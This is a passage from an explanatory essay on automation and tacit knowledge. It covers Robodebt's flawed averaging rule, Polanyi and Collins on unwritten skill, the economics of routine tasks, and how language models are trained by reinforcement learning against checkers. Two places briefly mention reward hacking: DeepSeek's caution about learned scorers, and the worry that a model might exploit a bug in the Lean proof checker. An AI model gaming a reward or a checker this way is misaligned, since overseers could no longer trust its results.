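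Australian law set unemployment and student benefits according to what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office had income figures from employers, but these often covered a whole year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared these figures with what people had reported while on benefits. If the two didn't match and the person didn't provide details such as payslips, the department spread the income reported by employers evenly across the period and treated the average as the person's earnings in every fortnight.

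Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13, earning nothing. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in that fortnight.

| Amount per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Next 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
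| Earnings according to the average | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$100 |

This person received the right amount. Under the averaging rule, however, the government calculates that it overpaid them by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and demands A$5,850 back. The rule would give the right answer for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight. But many patterns of earnings can add up to A$26,000 a year, and the law required the government to use what the person actually earned each fortnight.

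A programmer could have tested the division thoroughly without finding a bug, because the code matched its specification, which itself contradicted the law. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme's rules and was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. That was the wrong test, because the department didn't have the information it needed to say that anyone owed anything.

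Before 2015, officials sometimes averaged income, but they also looked into individual cases and could ask employers for records. Under Robodebt, the people accused of owing money had to find the evidence, sometimes from several years earlier. The program for abandoned babies also drew a conclusion when nobody could show otherwise, but an Act of Parliament required this assumption, and it favoured the baby.

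The royal commission into the scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way would be inconsistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet the following year didn't mention that the law would have to change. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled several times that an average couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, and it continued averaging other people's income. It relied on averages alone until November 2019, shortly before the government conceded a court case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the people it had pursued.

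In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement and found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The commission heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

McDermott and the Stanford doctors struggled to obtain their rules, but experts checked the results and could recognise a bad one. The averaging rule took one line and used figures the government already had. It took so little effort to run that the department could send out debt notices without anyone who understood the person's circumstances looking at the case first. We therefore can't judge whether a rule describes the work correctly by how hard it was to write or how easily a machine can follow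 it.

One of the commission's 57 recommendations was that agencies automating decisions should make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Checking Robodebt's central rule would not have needed much expertise. Anyone who compared it with the law could have seen that the rule used a yearly average of earnings, while the law used the earnings in each fortnight.

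## Which work could not be written as rules, and did that keep computers out of it?

Some skills are much harder to put into words than the rules Digital's experts left out when McDermott was building XCON. Most adults can ride a bicycle or recognise a friend's face, but few can explain how they do it. Philosophers wrote about this difficulty before offices had computers, and economists later used it to predict which jobs computers would take over.

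### Why a list of rules isn't a skill

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued against the idea that acting intelligently means consulting a rule and then obeying it. Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent learns them all by heart but still plays badly, because he can't tell which maxim suits the position or how to apply it. The teacher could add a rule for choosing between maxims, but the opponent could apply that one stupidly too and would need another, without end. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, makes a similar point with an instruction manual, which is useful only to someone who already knows how to use a screwdriver. If every skill needed its own instructions, nobody could begin.

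This regress shows that people must have some skills they exercise without consulting instructions, but not that machines can't do the same work. A computer's circuits carry out an instruction without interpreting it, so the regress stops there, provided the instructions cover every case. Ryle also accepted that one can always explain, at least in principle, why a skilled person tends to succeed.

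Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, doubted that skilled people could give such explanations themselves. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), and he called this kind of know-how **tacit knowledge**. One of his examples was that we can pick out a familiar face from a crowd without being able to say how. Another was the bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers into a curve, and the radius *r* of the curve that restores balance depends on the speed *v*, the angle of tilt θ and the strength of gravity *g*:

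*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan θ)

A cyclist who doubles their speed while leaning at the same angle has to follow a curve with four times the radius. Cyclists roughly obey this formula without having heard of it, and learning it wouldn't help a beginner stay upright, but it is more useful to an engineer. In 2005 the Japanese company Murata demonstrated a small robot that balanced on a bicycle using motion sensors and a flywheel. Its designers could work from physics and didn't need a cyclist to explain how to ride.

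The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus applied a similar argument to expert systems. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described how a learner driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has specified, whereas an experienced driver does it by feel. They argued that experts recognise a situation as similar to others they have met and see at once what to do, rather than applying the beginner's rules faster, so a knowledge engineer who asks them for rules gets the ones they followed as beginners. In one of the brothers' experiments, the chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers that he heard about once a second, and he held his own against a slightly weaker master. One player isn't enough to establish a theory of expertise, but Kaplan can hardly have been working through rules. The brothers concluded that expert systems would never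 match the best specialists. MYCIN did match specialists in its trial, although only on written summaries of ten cases.

For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at the copier manufacturer Xerox, filmed pairs of people using a photocopier with a built-in help system. The system had a plan for each job and displayed the next instruction when its sensors detected that the users had finished the last step. But it couldn't detect what they said about what had gone wrong, so when they pressed the right button for the wrong reason, it displayed the next instruction as if they had understood. Suchman compared a plan to the route a canoeist works out before going down rapids. The route is useful, but once in the water the canoeist responds to the current. The clerks at Lyons had done something similar when they worked around faulty figures from the bakeries.

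### Seven laboratories and a laser

Few of these arguments came with a clear test of whether written instructions were enough. The sociologist Harry Collins found one in laser building, because a laser either produces a beam or doesn't. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. At that pressure, an electric current tends to jump through the gas in an arc instead of spreading evenly. The equipment was affordable, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

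Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using only written sources, even with access to unpublished reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked in one. Another group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up.

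The electrodes, the metal parts that carry the current into the gas, caused particular trouble. The laboratory that supplied the design gave out equations for their shape and gave the impression that they had to be very precise. One British laboratory found them impossible to make. Another filed them roughly to shape from templates, an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of those lasers worked. Collins estimated that cooperation over the electrodes could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

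The scientists left some things out of their articles deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains enough to show that its authors have succeeded, but never enough to let anyone else do the same. Another scientist claimed to have always told visitors the truth, "but not the whole truth". But secrecy can't explain everything that was left out, because the inventors didn't fully understand the laser themselves. One had four contradictory theories of how it worked.

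Collins therefore has good evidence that the available instructions weren't enough, but his study can't rule out better ones. A later article gave scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American laboratory that decided to follow it began by phoning the authors to check the measurements. By then two Canadian firms were also making TEA lasers, so a customer could buy one without learning to build it.

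### What nobody has written down, and what perhaps nobody can

Collins later studied physicists who were measuring how long a vibrating sapphire crystal keeps ringing. They express this as a number, Q, and wanted a material with a high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. A Moscow group had reported values of up to 400 million, but for about 20 years nobody elsewhere got above roughly 50 million. Researchers from Glasgow then spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians worked in Glasgow twice. In June 1999 they measured a Q of more than 100 million in Glasgow.

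Part of the secret was a little grease on the thread that held the crystal. According to an editorial in Nature, the Western researchers struggled with various lubricants for years before they realised that one of the Russians sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) divides what people learn on such visits into five kinds. Some of the examples below come from elsewhere.

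| Kind of knowledge | Why instructions leave it out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps it back, or the journal has no room for it | Laser builders who answered questions but volunteered nothing |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't realise the learner needs it, and the learner doesn't know what to ask | Rules that Digital's experts forgot to mention |
| Ostensive | Words and pictures can't convey it, but pointing or touching can | How tight a clamp should feel |
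| Unrecognised | The expert doesn't know it matters | The grease on the thread |
| Uncognised, and perhaps uncognisable | People do it without knowing how | Forming a grammatical sentence in one's own language |

Much of this knowledge is tacit only for now. An expert can decide to share a trick or remember a forgotten rule, and anyone who knows about the grease can add it to the instructions. Omissions like these made up much of the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Native speakers' command of their language is harder to make explicit. Collins leaves open whether science will one day do so or whether language is a social achievement that nobody will explain by examining a brain.

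### How economists turned this into a prediction

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) used Polanyi's idea to explain how computers were changing jobs. They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to program them. A routine task can still be difficult, like a long calculation. Driving through city traffic was nonroutine, although most adults can do it.

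They described the economy with a simple formula for its output:

*Q* = (*R* + *C*)^(1−β) × *N*^β

*R* is routine work by people, *C* is work by computers, *N* is nonroutine work by people, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much nonroutine work matters. Because *R* and *C* are added, a computer can replace a person who does routine work. But *N* multiplies the total, so nonroutine workers become more valuable as computers get cheaper. If β is one half, for example, quadrupling routine work doubles the output of an extra hour of nonroutine work.

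To test this, Autor and colleagues needed to know what people did at work. They used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for which government examiners had visited workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 scales. The economists chose five of these scales, combined them with census and survey data on who held which job, and ranked the results against jobs in 1960, so the 1960 average for each type of task is 50.

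| Type of task | Examples | Scale used | 1970 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | Medical diagnosis, legal writing | Mathematical reasoning | 51.9 | 58.7 |
| Nonroutine interactive | Managing, persuading | Directing, controlling and planning | 50.7 | 62.2 |
| Routine cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation | Working to set limits or standards | 53.1 | 44.4 |
| Routine manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly | Finger dexterity | 53.5 | 49.2 |
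| Nonroutine manual | Cleaning, truck driving | Coordination of eyes, hands and feet | 46.2 | 41.3 |

Routine work declined as the theory predicted, and analytic and interactive work grew. The theory made no firm prediction for nonroutine manual work, which had been declining since 1960. Industries that had done more routine work in 1960 also took up computers faster. An industry whose share of routine tasks was ten percentage points higher in 1960 ranked about 19 places higher out of 100 for computer use in 1997. However, the share of routine tasks explained only a tenth of the differences between industries.

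From the 1970s onwards, industries that were quick to computerise shifted away from routine tasks faster than others did. The same industries showed no such pattern in the 1960s, so the shift probably didn't just continue an older trend. Autor and colleagues estimate that changes in tasks could explain 60% of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within jobs that kept the same name. In 1976 a government careers handbook described secretaries as typing, taking shorthand and dealing with callers. By 2000 it described them as training new staff and doing research online.

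But none of the five scales measures whether anyone could write down the rules for a job. Finger dexterity, for example, is as useful to a surgeon as to an assembly-line worker. The choice of scale also affected the results. When the economists tried a broader measure of routine cognitive work, they found a statistically significant link with computers only for the 1990s. The results are good evidence that computers changed the mix of tasks, but weaker evidence that a lack of explicit rules protected the tasks that grew.

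### Growth at the top and the bottom

In 2014 Autor gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to the difficulty of programming tasks that people understand only tacitly. He started from the claim that a programmer "must first fully understand the sequence of steps" in a task. If that is true, computers should have most trouble with two groups of jobs. Managers and professionals rely on judgement and persuasion, while cleaners, cooks and care workers have to see, move and respond to people in unpredictable places. Bookkeepers, clerks and machine operators, whose pay mostly falls between that of the two groups, do the work that is easiest to write down as steps.

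Employment had changed in roughly this way, a pattern economists call **polarisation**. In the United States, sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60% of employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012. Between 1993 and 2010, the share of middle-paid jobs fell in all 16 European countries that Autor compared, by between 4.9 percentage points in Portugal and 14.9 in Ireland. The share of low-paid jobs rose in 14 of them.

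Although the number of low-paid service jobs grew, their wages generally fell between 1999 and 2007, probably because people who could no longer find office or factory work competed for them. The theory didn't explain why growth in professional and managerial jobs slowed after 2000. Autor himself lists other influences on jobs and wages, including trade and weaker unions, so polarisation alone can't show which work computers couldn't do.

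Engineers already had two ways round the paradox. One was to change the surroundings until simple rules were enough. Robots could fit windscreens on an assembly line, where every car arrived in the same position, but people still replaced broken windscreens at the roadside. At Amazon, wheeled robots carried shelves across a flat warehouse floor to workers, who picked out the goods by hand. The Mathematical Tables Project had used the same method when it gave its workers black and red ink. The other way was machine learning, in which a program finds statistical patterns in examples. Autor expected it to improve, but in 2014 he still considered the obstacles to automating judgement and common sense "immense".

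### Driving, translation and recognising a chair

Susskind (2018), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics*, lists tasks that economists had declared out of reach shortly before machines began doing them. The first is driving. Autor and colleagues called driving through a city nonroutine in 2003, and a kind of driverless car appeared in 2005. The example is a little unfair, since the 2005 cars were racing across a desert without other traffic, and city driving took much longer. In 2014 Autor compared Google's experimental car to "a train running on invisible tracks". It relied on maps that engineers had prepared by hand, and it called for its human operator at an unexpected detour or when a police officer was directing traffic.

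The project became the company Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By early 2026 it was providing hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in several American cities. Its cars still use detailed maps and stay within areas the company has prepared, and they can send requests for advice to remote staff. When a power cut disabled traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent requests for confirmation at once that some blocked junctions while they waited.

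Collins might have expected this kind of trouble. Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge* quotes a later book of his that separates balancing on a bicycle, a bodily skill, from riding in traffic, which depends on conventions that road users share. A driver at a junction where the traffic lights are out has to work out what everyone else is about to do. But Waymo's cars dealt with thousands of dark traffic lights that day, so they don't lack this skill altogether, though they need help in some cases.

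Computers have gone further in translation. Autor and colleagues quoted the computer scientist Patrick Winston, who observed in 1999 that language programs failed on idioms, metaphors and ungrammatical sentences. In 2014 Autor found tools such as Google Translate sometimes accurate, usually only so-so and occasionally "unfathomable". In 2016 Google began replacing its system with a neural network. In 2026 an ordinary chatbot can translate a long document, including its idioms, and explain its choice of phrase. Translators still take responsibility for contracts and other texts where a mistake would be expensive, but many now spend their time correcting a machine's draft.

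Autor's example for image recognition was a chair. A programmer might define one as something with legs, a seat and a back, but some chairs have no legs or back, and dropping those requirements would let in tables. He also reported a deeper doubt, that a chair is something people make to sit on and a program that compares shapes might never learn what an object is for. Yet in 2015 a neural network made fewer errors than a trained person on a well-known test that involved sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Current models can also explain why a traffic cone would make an uncomfortable seat, though they still misread some pictures that people find easy. Polanyi's example was recognising a face, which phones have done to unlock since 2017.

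The 2003 paper made a more qualified claim than its later reputation suggests. It described the need for explicit instructions as a constraint "at present", and a footnote mentioned that researchers were developing software to recognise patterns. It is still largely right as an account of what firms used computers for between 1960 and 1998. The mistake was to treat a limit of conventional programming as a lasting property of the tasks.

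### Machines that don't copy people

Autor explained the success of machine learning by saying that it infers rules people apply but cannot state. On this view, the tasks had been routine all along, and computers had uncovered the procedure. Susskind disagrees, arguing that a machine can use any procedure that works, even if people do the task differently. People's inability to describe their own methods therefore stops a machine only if it has to copy those methods.

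His best example is the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol. In the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, a move experts had considered terrible, and went on to win. AlphaGo had studied 30 million moves from human games, but a later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. Chess had already shown that a machine could win without learning. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran on rules that its programmers had mostly written by hand, and it examined about 200 million positions a second. Grandmasters don't play that way, so the programmers didn't have to work out how grandmasters choose their moves.

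Susskind's medical example is less convincing. In 2017 Stanford researchers trained a program on 129,450 images of skin conditions, and it identified cancers about as accurately as dermatologists. Susskind argues that we have no reason to expect its rules to resemble a doctor's. But equal accuracy can't show that the rules differ, and Susskind acknowledges that such systems are hard to inspect. Better evidence came later, when some of the researchers reported that the program was more likely to classify a spot as cancerous if the photograph included a ruler. Doctors often measure the spots that worry them. The program had learned a rule that worked on its pictures but that no doctor would use, which supports Susskind's argument and also shows why a different method can be dangerous.

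Susskind proposes replacing "routine" with "routinisable". A task is routinisable if someone can find a routine for it that a machine can follow, whether or not that routine resembles the human method. The new term describes what machines can do more accurately, but it is less useful for forecasting. Using the old term, Autor and colleagues could make a testable prediction in 2003 that a job was safe from automation, whereas it is hard to tell whether a task is routinisable until someone has tried to automate it.

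Autor's strong version of the claim about steps is therefore false. Machines now translate, recognise faces and drive taxis, although nobody ever stated all the steps. The lack of rules did delay the automation of such work by decades, because hand-written programs were the main tool available. The delay ended when researchers found ways to train programs on examples and scores.

In his lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) uses Polanyi's distinction to separate AI from traditional computing, which carries out rules that people have made explicit. A program that learns needs something else in place of those rules. The Stanford program needed pictures labeled with a diagnosis, and AlphaGo Zero needed the rules of Go, which determine who has won.

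People still pick up much of their tacit knowledge by working alongside someone who already has it, as the laser builders did. Autor asks whether people can acquire judgement without the "grunt work" that AI increasingly does. A junior translator who no longer writes first drafts may find it harder to learn what is wrong with the machine's drafts.

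## How do language models learn work that nobody has written rules for?

An engineer who can't get a skilled worker to explain a job can sometimes record the worker doing it. In 1946 and 1947, General Electric, the machine-tool maker Gisholt and a few smaller firms tried this with machinists, who cut metal parts on lathes and milling machines guided by cranks and levers. With **record-playback** control, a machinist made one part while magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements. The machine could then repeat those movements from the tape, and General Electric's system did so to within a thousandth of an inch.

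The rival method, **numerical control**, began with the engineering drawing. A programmer described the part mathematically, worked out the path the cutting tool should take and broke that path into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. In *Forces of Production*, first published in 1984, the historian David Noble (2011) compares this method to the Jacquard loom of 1804, for which someone drew the pattern on graph paper and punched it into cards. He compares record-playback to the later player pianos, whose rolls recorded a pianist's performance. In Noble's view, the record-playback tape captured the machinist's tacit knowledge along with the movements.

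*Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979) gives two main reasons why numerical control won. One was money from the US Air Force, which wanted complicated parts for fast aircraft and spent at least $62 million on the technology between 1949 and 1959. It paid for more than 100 of the machines in its contractors' factories, and committed to this when only one complete machine existed. The other reason was control of the workshop, because a machinist who makes the tape also sets the speed of the work. General Electric had begun its project soon after the biggest strike in its history. "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do," said one person who saw record-playback demonstrated.

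Noble concedes that record-playback couldn't make the air force's most complex parts, which required the tool to move along four or five axes at once. A tape also repeats the same movements even when the metal is harder or the tool has worn down. In a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die software firm, objected that small workshops had adopted numerical control too, and that it worked only with an experienced machinist in charge. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book there, replied that 60% of the machines were in plants with more than 100 employees, but he also thought Noble had overstated the loss of skill.

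Later evidence is more about jobs than control. According to *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, industries more exposed to computerised tools between 1970 and 2010 became more productive and employed fewer production workers, though union members largely escaped the losses. Noble has good evidence that managers wanted control of the work, but weaker evidence that this is why numerical control won, because the air force would have had a reason to choose it anyway.

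### A draughts program that improved with practice

A recording of a machinist can't be better than the machinist. In 1959, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, described a draughts (checkers) program that got past this limit. The program looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it might reach. Each score was a weighted sum of features, such as how many more pieces it had than its opponent and how freely its pieces could move. Samuel wrote the list of features but left the program to find most of the weights.

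The program learned by comparing two scores for the same position, one it calculated at once and one it got by looking further ahead. If the first score was 2 and the second was 5, the program had underrated the position, so it increased the weights of the features that had counted in the position's favour. It also played against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed, and when the learning version won, the copy took on its weights.

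Samuel reported that after eight or ten hours of play, his checkers program could play better than he could. The program adjusted the weights it used to score positions, but Samuel fixed the weight for having more pieces. Otherwise, the program could have made its scores agree with each other while losing every game. Even with that weight fixed, long practice sometimes made the program worse.

### From predicting text to passing a check

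Developers usually train a language model in three stages, starting with predicting text. The model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and uses them to give a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose the text is "The clerk rejected the claim because the receipt was missing". If the model gives "missing" a probability of 20% after the first nine words, its error, or loss, is −ln(0.20), or about 1.61. Training adjusts the parameters slightly to make "missing" more likely. If its probability rises to 25%, the loss falls to about 1.39.

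Developers train the model to predict the next word over trillions of tokens of text. Nobody has to mark its predictions, because the text already contains the right answer. To predict well, the model has to pick up grammar, facts and much about how people handle things like expense claims. But the text includes bad advice as well as good, and the model learns to continue both.

The second stage is imitation. People write or choose good answers to typical requests, and developers train the model to predict them. This is the closest modern equivalent of record-playback, but a tape makes only one kind of part, while a model can also respond sensibly to requests that weren't among the examples.

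The third stage is **reinforcement learning**, in which the model makes attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. One of the fullest public accounts is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For an experimental model called R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped imitation and went straight from predicting text to reinforcement learning. The model attempted each question 16 times. Programs compared its final answers in mathematics with the known ones and ran its code on prepared test cases. The model also got credit for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places, but nothing checked whether the reasoning made sense.

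During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer and began to include the word "wait", followed by a review of earlier steps. DeepSeek hadn't written any instruction to do this. But the model's training text already included plenty of examples of people checking their work, so reinforcement learning may have made an existing behaviour more common rather than created a new one.

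R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an argument. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek brought back imitation, training the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It also rewarded the model for using a higher proportion of words in the right language, which made its answers slightly less accurate. Questions without a definite answer needed a different checker, so DeepSeek trained other models to score helpfulness and safety. It used these scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use risked reward hacking, where a model gets high scores without doing the work the scores are meant to measure.

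### One update, worked through

Suppose a model has to read a folder of receipts and work out how much the firm owes an employee. The checker compares its total with the one the clerk recorded. The model makes eight attempts, and two of them match. DeepSeek's formula gives each attempt a weight:

weight = (score − mean score) / standard deviation

The mean is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean:

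√[(2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8] = √0.1875 ≈ 0.433

| | Each of the 2 passes | Each of the 6 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0 |
| Score − mean | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Weight | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Training then adjusts the parameters to make the two passing attempts more likely and the six failures less likely, in proportion to these weights. The full formula also discourages large changes in a single update and penalises the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. Rarer successes get larger weights, so if only one of the eight attempts had passed, its weight would have been +2.65.

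The update gives every step in an attempt the same weight. Suppose one of the passing attempts counted a $20 taxi fare twice and missed a $20 lunch, so the total came out right. The update makes both mistakes slightly more likely. Double counting usually gives a wrong total, so it should become less likely overall across thousands of attempts, but only if the folders vary enough that the mistakes stop cancelling out.

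If all eight attempts pass, every score equals the mean of 1, so the top of the fraction is zero. The standard deviation is also zero. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), which applies the method to questions about videos, adds a small constant to the bottom of the fraction to avoid dividing by zero, so the weight is zero. The same happens if all eight fail. Equal scores provide no basis for preferring one attempt to another, so the model learns nothing from these attempts.

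If a model has a probability *p* of passing on each attempt, the chance that a group of eight contains both passes and failures is:

1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸

When reinforcement learning compares a model's attempts at a task, it needs both successes and failures. The chance that eight attempts include both is 99% if the model gets the task right half the time, but only 8% if it gets it right 1% or 99% of the time. Developers therefore need tasks that are hard for the model but not hopeless. Reinforcement learning comes last because a model that hadn't already learned from text would produce gibberish and fail every attempt.

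Scores between 0 and 1 make ties less common. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a document-reading model that developers trained with the same formula on about 220,000 examples. A program could calculate a graded score for every task. Scores from a rubric like the one for expense claims would work just as well in the formula, as long as the rubric can be applied automatically.

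### What can be specified and what can be verified

In November 2025 Karpathy said that conventional software "easily automates what you can specify", while trained software "easily automates what you can verify" (quoted in the O'Reilly column). By "specify" he means writing the procedure, not describing the result, so his contrast matches the difference between the claim about steps and the claim about checks.

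Karpathy gives three conditions for training a model this way, and they amount to asking whether the model can practise:

- **Resetting:** the model can start again from the same point. It can have the same folder of receipts as often as it likes, but it can't make a second first impression on a real customer.
- **Efficiency:** it can make many attempts. Thousands of copies can add up receipts at once, whereas a new crop takes a season to grow.
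- **Reward:** an automatic process can score each attempt, as the clerk's recorded total allows here.

In the full post, which MarketNews reprinted, Karpathy compares this with the 1980s, when the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job was whether the job followed fixed rules, as typing and bookkeeping did. This is close to what economists call routine work. When nobody can verify the result, he expects developers to rely on imitation, which is weaker, or to hope that skills learned on other tasks carry over.

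The O'Reilly column welcomes this focus on verification but warns that checking AI's work may be harder than training the models. Karpathy also qualifies the idea in a 2026 talk, summarised in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, where he describes users as "slightly at the mercy" of what the laboratories decide to train on. His example is chess, which improved sharply between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because of what the company had put into the training data. Models can still do a task badly when it meets all three conditions, because nobody has trained them on it. Karpathy now expects machines to automate everything eventually, with verifiability mainly deciding the order.

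### A law, or a summary of past benchmarks?

The AI researcher Jason Wei made a stronger claim in July 2025, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. The law holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable, which can be illustrated with two of the essay's examples, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size and judging a new diet, such as eating only bison and broccoli.

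| Property | Packing hexagons | A new diet |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good solution is | Smaller is better | Some care about weight, others about living longer |
| Checking is fast | A computer measures the result at once | The effects take years |
| Many solutions can go through the check together | Millions, with enough computers | Each diet needs its own group of people |
| The check closely tracks quality | The measurement is the quality | Exercise, income and luck also affect health |
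| Solutions can be ranked | Any small improvement scores higher | Small differences are hard to detect |

Google gave the hexagon problem to AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model proposes programs, a checker scores what they produce, and the best programs become the starting point for the next round. Wei points out that one good answer to a valuable unsolved problem is enough here, whereas in ordinary machine learning a model has to do well on problems it hasn't seen.

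Wei's main evidence for the law is that most benchmarks, the standard sets of problems on which researchers compare models, have been easy to check, and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei observes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Researchers have therefore rarely measured progress on work that is hard to check, so there are few hard-to-check benchmarks to compare with the solved ones. Wei also doesn't give a scale on which one task could be twice as verifiable as another, so nobody can test whether the relationship is proportional.

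Translation does not fit the law neatly. Models became good translators largely by learning to predict text, although no program could reliably judge a translation. Text prediction has all five properties, but its check only measures whether the model expected the right next word. So training on a task that was easy to check also taught models one that was much harder to check.

Factoring causes the opposite problem. The answer is easy to check, but a model that guesses the factors of a 2,048-bit number will fail every time and learn nothing. Wei could reply that factoring lacks the fifth property, since a near miss scores no better than a wild guess, or that factoring a number that large is impossible in practice. But if every failure can count as proof that the task was impossible, no result could refute the second half of the law.

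Wei's idea is more useful for explaining why training works when it does. The update above depends on scores that are quick to calculate, mostly right and different from one another, which is roughly what the five properties require. Wei also notes that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and good tests make code much easier to judge. How verifiable a task is therefore depends partly on how much of this work people have already done.

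### Seventeen million lines and a nearly perfect checker

Mathematicians have done an unusual amount of it. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and its users have spent years building Mathlib, a shared library of known mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe adding the theory behind the Riemann hypothesis, along with an exact statement of the hypothesis itself. The mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it concerns the zeta function, ζ, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. In words, the statement in Mathlib is roughly:

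```
For every complex number s,
if   ζ(s) = 0
and  s is not -2, -4, -6 and so on
and  s is not 1
then the real part of s is 1/2
```

The line about 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at that point, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

This specification contains almost no hint of how to prove anything. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model, Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, says that it came with a four-page note and no paper. A referee reading one line a second, day and night, would need more than six months to finish.

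Lean's users certified the proof the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the four things they had to establish:

1. Mathlib's statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent programs compared them.
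4. Every step is valid. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no unproved assumption in its 175,187 files. On 25 November another group at Anthropic, also using Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines, which passed as well. The checkers had accepted the first version even though it was more than 200 times as long, because they test only whether a proof is valid, not whether anyone will understand it. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't fully prove.

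A computer checked this proof first, and people are still doing the reading and retelling that De Millo and colleagues considered essential. But people were essential to the first of the four points, because if the statement in Mathlib had been subtly wrong, every checker would have accepted a proof of the wrong thing.

The checkers have also had faults. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post from the week before Alpöge's proof, mentions a bug that could have let Lean accept a false statement, and recommends extra tests whenever an AI has written the code. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spate of such bugs in 2026, when AI became very good at finding them. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem, though Breitner hadn't seen one do so without being asked. In response, Breitner wrote con-leche, a checker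 that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming ordinary set theory is consistent. It was one of the programs that accepted Alpöge's proof.

Software testers would call a checker like this very nearly sound, because almost everything it accepts is right. People can therefore safely accept a proof it has passed, even a long or strange one from a source nobody trusts. A model can make any number of attempts, and no mathematician has to look at the failures.

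### What people write and what the machine finds

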